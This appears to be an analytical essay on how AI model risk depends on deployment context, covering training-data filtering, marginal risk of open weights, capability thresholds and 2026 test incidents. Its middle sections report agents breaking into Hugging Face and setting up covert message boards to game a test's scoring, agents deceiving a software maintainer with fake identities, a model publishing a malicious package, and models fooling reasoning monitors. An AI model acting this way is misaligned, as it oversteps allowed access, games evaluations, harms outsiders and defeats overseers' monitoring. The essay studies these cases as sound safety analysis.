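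A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. For one version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. For another, they first ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

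The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as before on everything else. These results held through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards suppress knowledge the model has already learned, and one of them quickly stopped working even when researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles.

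Refusals only mask an ability, while filtering the training data keeps most of the knowledge out of the weights, so the filtered model's safety carries over to settings the developer never considered. But a scaffold can still supply the missing facts. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. They point out that anyone who can find such a passage may not need the model much.

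The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, not about weapons themselves. The attack was also small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

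How much text a developer removes from the training data probably matters as well. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related text in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores, though the remaining half may still have been enough to learn from.

For hacking, the largest experiment comes from Moonshot, which removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of attacking real software flaws:

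| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled K3's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the new training had added to its score. Most of the improvement presumably came from better general programming, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining a model that it sells for programming. Filtering probably limits hacking ability less than it limits knowledge of particular viruses, because facts about those viruses come from a small set of documents, whereas hacking uses much the same skills as ordinary software work.

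Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and its cuts did move its model's hacking ability from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. But under this rule, how dangerous a developer's model may be depends on what its least cautious rivals release.

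### Marginal risk in six steps

Moonshot was reasoning about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account. It applies a six-step analysis to two threats, automated searches for software flaws and sexualised images of real people made without their consent.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexualised images |
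|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what? | Anyone from lone hackers to states looks for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | Considerable, since attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Considerable, since photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same tools in defenders' hands | Few, mainly removal by online platforms |
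| 4. What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use | Many known cases, with models tuned to particular people and easy for amateurs to use |
| 5. How easily can defenders adapt? | Fairly easily, because AI helps them and they have better access to their own systems | With difficulty, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

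They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a lot in the second. They also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had left some steps incomplete, which helps explain why experts had disagreed. The framework does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness, and it cannot cover threats nobody has thought of.

The answer for hacking has not lasted. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence points the same way. In October, *Open-weight models*, a running collection of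 findings from the research group Epoch AI, reported a test using security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A published fix shows where the flaw is, so an attacker with a fast model can exploit it against people who have not yet updated. This casts doubt on the assumption in step 6 that better models would not upset the balance. The assumption about tools has held up better. Anthropic gave selected defenders its Mythos Preview model months before similar open models arrived, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. The 2024 answer also covered only finding flaws, not all of hacking.

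Step 4 is harder to settle. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Blanco also reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. An assessor who counts only known misuse could therefore write "none" in that box. I would put limited weight on the lack of known attacks, since a month is short and an attacker's private copy leaves no records with Z.ai.

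The answer for intimate images still looks right for open models as a group, but closed models now look worse by comparison than they did. Kapoor and colleagues noted that developers of closed models can enforce limits on such images. Yet when users of X had Grok sexualise photographs of strangers, xAI was running the model and could have blocked the requests from the start.

The answer is different again for the next open image model. If many public models already make these images, one more may add almost no harm, even though the models together do great harm. Both answers are correct under the framework, the first for a single release and the second for all releases together. Developers decide on one release at a time, which is how the gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues fear could happen.

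### How far behind open models are

Marginal risk also depends on how soon open models can do what only closed models could do previously. In its July analysis, AISI ran 70 hacking exercises and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

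In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on hacking. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened again, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. AISI had also warned that its estimate might not hold after closed models made large jumps in April.

When models improve this fast, a few months can make a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, used The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to build attacks on the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. Yet K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, and three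 months later Moonshot's new model scored more than twice as high as K3 on the company's own test.

The vetting, filters and monitoring around a closed model can keep a hacking ability away from most attackers for roughly half a year. After that, someone else releases an open-weight model with a similar ability, however well the first company guards its own.

### Whether the context has gone

Some of the deployment context remains after the release. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so most people who want to use it have to rent it from a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such companies know which models they run and could help monitor them. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from models of this size to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining such models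 takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

Renting weakens that barrier. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker can rent a cheap copy on a machine whose owner might notice the attack, or pay more for a private copy that nobody monitors. Private copies are getting cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before.

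Users' lack of skill still offers some protection, at least in biology. Defenders are also still in place, and they can download the same models. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Risky Business News reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, have urged organisations to prepare. Risky Business News interprets this as an admission that nobody can now restrict strong hacking tools to well-meaning people.

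As part of their method, Tse and colleagues hold that the same model's risk can be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on how well the society that receives it can withstand attacks at the time. If they are right, even the risk of a downloadable model depends partly on its context.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor went further, writing that if the defences that matter are outside the model, open and closed release might not differ much in safety. This seems right for phishing, their main example.

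Their claim also holds for closed models with poor safeguards. In the joint assessment, which appeared before Moonshot had published K3's weights, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result for an open model, GLM-5.2, which the nonprofit SaferAI found refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. If a closed model does no better, an attacker has little reason to prefer the open one.

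But Narayanan and Kapoor did consider monitoring a potential safety advantage of closed models. Since then, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have increased that advantage by building stronger filters and vetting around their hacking models. Publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5 would add far more danger than publishing those of a model with few safeguards.

The developer also has no control over the context that remains after an open release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and bring it back with a new filter, but Z.ai could do nothing similar once it had published GLM-5.3's weights. It released the model in stages, first to vetted security partners, then through its own service, and finally as a download. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work for Z.ai, present this as good practice, while Fasano and colleagues say the company released the model without meaningful safeguards.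 They can both be right, because staging gives defenders a head start but doesn't restrict the copies that people download afterwards.

The risk of publishing weights therefore depends on hosts, defenders and prices that the developer cannot influence and that will change after the release. Better scaffolds and cheaper computing will help attackers, but other changes will help defenders. A hacking model probably becomes less dangerous with age, as people use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would have found. A model that could help someone make a virus may stay dangerous for much longer, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to reach people than software updates do.

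## Models that cause harm without a malicious user

The case for attributing danger to the model is weaker when someone downloads it to attack a hospital, because that person has already decided to do harm, and stronger when nobody intends harm and the model breaks rules while working on an ordinary assignment. Such rule-breaking can happen during training or testing, before the developer has released the model.

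In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that a powerful model can endanger the public while only its developer has it. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Many companies' safety policies at the time concentrated on tests before release, which suit products like cars and toys that mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR wanted developers to test earlier, forecast what their next models would be able to do, and secure the weights. It compared this to research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strong precautions long before anyone uses the results.

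Theft and secret misuse still require a person with bad intentions. Only METR's third possibility involves no malicious user, and in January 2025 it was mostly a forecast. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each reported that agents had attacked real outsiders during tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a particular flaw, which it must exploit to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI describes the sequence of events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

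| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the notes as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decide not to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
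| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents |

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and four private code repositories.

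The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours what the flags had to be. They held back from submitting them because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program never read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

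Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while it was spreading took part, though a few refused. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may be distorted. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them, and it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

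The agents' users were not malicious. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to attack one assigned program, and the agents used forbidden means to reach that goal. This falls short of a model pursuing goals of its own. But OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is close to the resource-seeking that worried Matteucci and colleagues in 2023.

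### Changing the model, then the setting

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares do not show that the research model was more likely to attack, since 95% of all the agents in the test may have run on it.

The return of the message board is better evidence. OpenAI had erased the first one, and agents running on the research model built another about two days later. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and parts of its training had rewarded cheating and improvised communication. The model apparently kept these habits when its surroundings changed. But the impossible tasks also came back, and they might have led another persistent model to build a board too.

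OpenAI later ran something closer to a controlled experiment, in a simulated environment built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It added "honeypots", decoys designed to elicit attacks on the security systems around a task. OpenAI found that, with safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, though it solved some of the tasks properly. Both models ran in the same environment, so the difference must come from their weights.

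OpenAI also varied the setting by replacing its usual short, generic test prompt with the scaffold and standing instructions of its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, this could cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records OpenAI checked. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and it concluded that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the incident. The company has an interest in that conclusion and reached it knowing what to look for, but a hundredfold drop is hard to explain by hindsight alone.

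Either change would therefore have removed most of the danger. If the hundredfold reduction applied to Sol in the honeypot test, its rate would fall from 56% to roughly 0.6%.

A low rate of attacks may still be too high for a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did. If 20,000 agents each had a 0.6% chance of attacking something, about 120 would attack. The true number is probably lower, because the 56% comes from the hardest tasks. But in July one agent's message brought more than 50 others to the board within a few hours, so a few attempts could be enough to involve many agents.

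### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI's incident began in the same month, during 122 runs of a simulated network attack with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

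In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

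Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap if the runs were independent, but they were not. One line of activity accounted for most of the actions, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe no permitted solution existed, so a model that happened to receive more of those prompts would look worse. The mistake doesn't explain everything, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

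AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when testing earlier models, and it had never before observed a model targeting real people with deception. If the test conditions were roughly the same as before, the newer models caused the change. The same test set-up can be reasonable for one generation of models and become dangerous with the next.

### Replaying an incident with the evidence altered

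Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then reached a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

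Anthropic then restarted the models from points in the middle of these records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its incident, Opus 4.7 had recognised that the target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. The two models were given different corrections, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that some models respond to clearer context much more readily than others.

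In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such an action only after correctly reasoning that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates predict for real systems.

The deployment context mattered here too. Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, has hacking filters that would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied closely. Anthropic also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

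But one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Such a monitor is part of the deployment context, but how well it works depends on the model it monitors. Similarly, OpenAI found that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol overall but could evade monitors of its reasoning when testers told it to try.

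Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise or of attempts to avoid oversight. Evidence from more ordinary work is also fairly reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and confirmed no case of research sabotage. Those were earlier models, but the contrast suggests that very hard hacking tasks bring out behaviour that everyday programming does not.

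### Why two tests of Astra disagree

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Supply-chain attacks reach victims through software they trust, and AISI's agent had attempted one in July. In OpenAI's honeypot test, however, Astra had behaved perfectly, unlike Sol.

Several explanations are possible:

- OpenAI based the honeypot test on the Hugging Face incident, and Astra's training had put special emphasis on respecting restrictions and staying within scope. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of temptation without learning to avoid every similar one.
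- The honeypots represented the security systems around a test, while AISI's simulation involved the maintainers of outside software projects. A model may treat these differently, especially if its instructions mention only one of them.
- Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. A weaker model may never get far enough with a supply-chain attack for the testers to count it.
- A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and the two simulations may not have been equally convincing.

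Running Sol and Astra through both tests, with and without an explicit ban on touching outside systems, could help separate these explanations. If the ban stopped Astra's attacks, the instructions would be partly at fault. If Astra attacked despite the ban, the honeypot result would seem to reflect a narrow lesson from training.

One model can look safer than another on one measure and riskier on a second, even within a single simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra triggered 34 serious warnings over 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, but searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. A few days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the model's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

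A propensity is harder to attribute to a model than a capability. One success under fair conditions is enough to establish a capability, so testers can look for the best result across many settings. A propensity is a set of rates, one for each setting, and two models can rank differently from one setting to another. To call a model untrustworthy in itself, one would want bad results from several settings designed by different people. Astra does not meet that standard, but Mythos 5 comes close, since it had the worst record in both AISI's test and Anthropic's simulations.

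### Acting on the surroundings first

Researchers may need years to explain such differences, and companies are deploying agents now. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that too little is known about which capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control. It therefore recommends working on three things outside the model. (It uses "deployment context" more narrowly than usual, for only the first of these.)

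| Element | Meaning | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What the system is for and where it runs | Decide whether the stakes are high, and look for failures that could spread to connected systems |
| Affordances | The resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world | Remove any that the task does not need, and consider every action that the others make possible |
| Permissions | What the system may do with its affordances | Grant the minimum that the task requires |

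Stix and colleagues count AI research and development among the high-stakes contexts, so their advice would have covered both OpenAI's and AISI's tests. AISI's agents needed to download tools but did not need access to the whole internet, and AISI has since begun building finer network controls. OpenAI had given many agents the same login details for its package server, but stopped doing so for new research work after the July crash. Both changes take less effort than finding out why a model cheats, and they work whichever model is running.

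The advice to consider every action is harder to follow. OpenAI's staff had set up a server for installing software, and the agents turned it into a message board and then exploited previously unknown flaws. What a system can do with its surroundings depends partly on how inventive the model is, so a list of affordances that is complete for a weak model may be incomplete for a strong one. The playbook also predicts that strong future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access.

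Stix and colleagues do not expect careful limits to last, because companies and governments have economic and strategic reasons to give AI systems broader access in more important settings. The playbook predicts that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be a model with the wrong goals or a malfunction, so solving alignment would not completely remove the danger. The playbook's remedies for that state include continuous monitoring, emergency plans and rules about which deployments are acceptable.

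The playbook separates harmful events into three types. Deviations are fairly easy to contain, while bounded losses of control are difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and could mean human extinction. The 2026 incidents were probably deviations. In AISI's case, a vigilant maintainer helped limit the damage by rejecting the code, but people may not be able to stop a more capable agent in the same way.

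Better tests of the model would help, but they can miss serious problems. Anthropic reports that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the Mythos 5 incident. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain. It has also made its test environments more secure and signed an agreement that lets METR investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic holds that secure environments are only one layer of defence, and that its models should behave well even when the other layers fail.

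## What follows for capability thresholds

A model can do harm before its release, so its developer needs a rule for when to start taking stronger precautions. Many developers use capability thresholds. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking on 1 September 2026, two days before releasing it, it said the model could break into many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI rated the model, but its explanation also depends on tools and access, which are outside the model.

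### From threat model to release

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of who could cause a severe harm and how AI would help them. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. It defines levels of ability that would make the harm meaningfully more likely. A "High" model makes existing kinds of attack easier, and a "Critical" one could make a new kind possible.
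3. It tests the model. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a level. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges all the evidence and can ask for deeper investigation.
4. It adds safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.
5. The committee judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of the planned release, and the company's leadership decides.

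Only the levels and the tests are about the model, and even the tests account for context. OpenAI wants the tests to approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model, with the best available scaffolds and almost no refusals. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also try retraining the model. This is close to measuring the capability envelope for that attacker. In principle, the same weights could be rated below High as a hosted service but High as a download. Letting customers retrain an existing model can also require a new assessment.

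### Context in the wording

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table separates the ability described in each threshold from the clauses about something outside the model. The wording dates from April 2025 for OpenAI, April 2026 for Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds, and September 2025 for Google DeepMind.

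| Threshold | Ability | Clauses about context |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "Novice" actors; a comparison with "tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enabling the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat from start to finish | An expert user, or a model "connected to tools and equipment" and working "without human intervention" |
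| OpenAI, hacking, High | Automating whole attacks, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | "Existing bottlenecks"; "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack | "Tool-augmented"; "many hardened real-world critical systems"; "without human intervention"; "only a high level desired goal" |
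| Anthropic, biology and chemistry, lower | "Significantly help" people make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | People "with basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry, upper | The same, for catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" |
| Google DeepMind, biology | "Uplift" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Low to medium resourced actors"; "reference scenarios" |
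| Google DeepMind, hacking | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause the same | A comparison with attacks made without generative AI |

Each of these thresholds depends partly on conditions outside the model. A tester can reproduce some of them, such as tools, well-protected targets and the absence of human help. But a test alone can't measure "additional expected harm", because that depends on how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore count as High at OpenAI without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

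The passage of time also affects the conditions differently. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a model does not drop below High when its rivals catch up. The definition of Critical refers to "hardened" systems without giving a date. As software makers fix the flaws that models like Astra find, Astra may one day fail against every hardened system and no longer meet that definition, even though its weights have not changed.

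When OpenAI restated that definition for Astra, it left out "tool-augmented" and wrote only "the model". This made little practical difference, because Astra had tools in the tests, but the new wording attributes to the model an ability that the original attributed to the model and its tools together.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 had no hacking threshold. An earlier version had described worrying hacking abilities without deciding where the threshold should be, and the new one dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues show what this meant in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High and introduced safeguards and a vetted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had no threshold to apply but still restricted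 the model to selected defenders. A company can therefore be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then have no earlier promise to hold it to.

### How a Critical model reached the public

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it covers. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

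Some of the strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from tests in which human experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it developed an attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

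The security company Irregular tested Astra without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is compatible with the results of OpenAI's own expert tests, because Irregular may have allowed less time or defined "hardened" more strictly. But the Critical definition requires attacks on *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI's public account of its tests covers one browser and one operating system. The rating therefore seems to rest partly on a cautious judgement by OpenAI about how Astra would do against other systems.

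OpenAI's 2025 framework also required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said the safeguards for such a model had to prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model took without permission. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and the leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

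OpenAI therefore appears to have worked out its Critical standard while preparing the first model that needed one. Whether this complied with the halt clause depends on whether the September list counts as a specified standard and whether the smaller training runs that continued in August count as development. At the end of September, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the evidence it should require before continuing a large training run.

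The release of Astra was consistent with its "Critical" rating. The rating describes what a well-equipped user could do with the filters off, while the released version refuses or blocks most requests for such help. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first. In practice, a developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but must show that the deployment context will contain the danger.

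How much the developer has to show can also depend on its competitors. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's. So another company's decision could weaken the safeguards OpenAI requires for the same weights.

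### From capability to expected harm

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the expected harm from it, for example to a billion dollars of additional damage a year. In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended using expected harm to define thresholds for misuse. They wanted developers to use risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds, and not to decide on a release from an estimate alone.

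Anterola and colleagues build on that work. For each kind of attack they calculate

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average damage from a success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. They then multiply the added harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

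In a hypothetical example, a capability threshold is set at $1 billion of added damage a year. A successful fraud by a gang causes $50,000 of damage, and a successful intrusion by skilled hackers causes $20 million.

| Release of the same model | Fraud gangs | Skilled hackers | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 attempts, 2% succeed | 200 attempts, 5% succeed | – |
| Vetted customers only | 10,000 attempts, 2% succeed | 210 attempts, 5% succeed | $10 million |
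| Public, with filters | 20,000 attempts, 3% succeed | 400 attempts, 10% succeed | $620 million |
| Open weights | 60,000 attempts, 5% succeed | 600 attempts, 15% succeed | $1.74 billion |

With public access, for instance, 600 successful frauds cost $30 million and 40 successful intrusions cost $800 million. Losses without the model would have been $210 million, so the model adds $620 million. The added losses are below the threshold with vetted or public access and above it with open weights. Relative to public access, the release factor is about 0.016 for vetted customers and 2.8 for open weights.

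A capability threshold would classify the model the same way in every row, unless the testers changed their methods for open weights. But the risk estimate is sensitive to how well the filters work. If they were slightly worse and 15% of the skilled hackers' attempts succeeded with public access, the added damage would be $1.02 billion, and the public release would exceed the risk threshold too.

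Anterola and colleagues' own estimate is much larger: public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage. They start from cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To get the added damage below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. They conclude that only internal use is clearly below $1 billion, and that vetted access might be if audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked well enough.

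The paper describes these figures as illustrations, and its success rates, numbers of attempts and release factors were chosen without measurements. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. The paper assumes that AI does nothing for defenders, who probably benefit most against that kind of crime. Removing all the harm from low-skill crime would still leave about $18 billion. The $1 billion threshold comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones, so the two are not really comparable.

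They propose a capability threshold as the minimum standard for hacking. A model would need stronger safeguards if its rate of completing The Last Ones, in a fixed scaffold with a budget of 100 million tokens, was distinguishable from zero. They say this standard does not depend on the dollar estimates, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack even once. They would count a model only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its completion rate was above zero, so that a single lucky run could not decide the result. But with the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after even one success, so one lucky run would still be enough.

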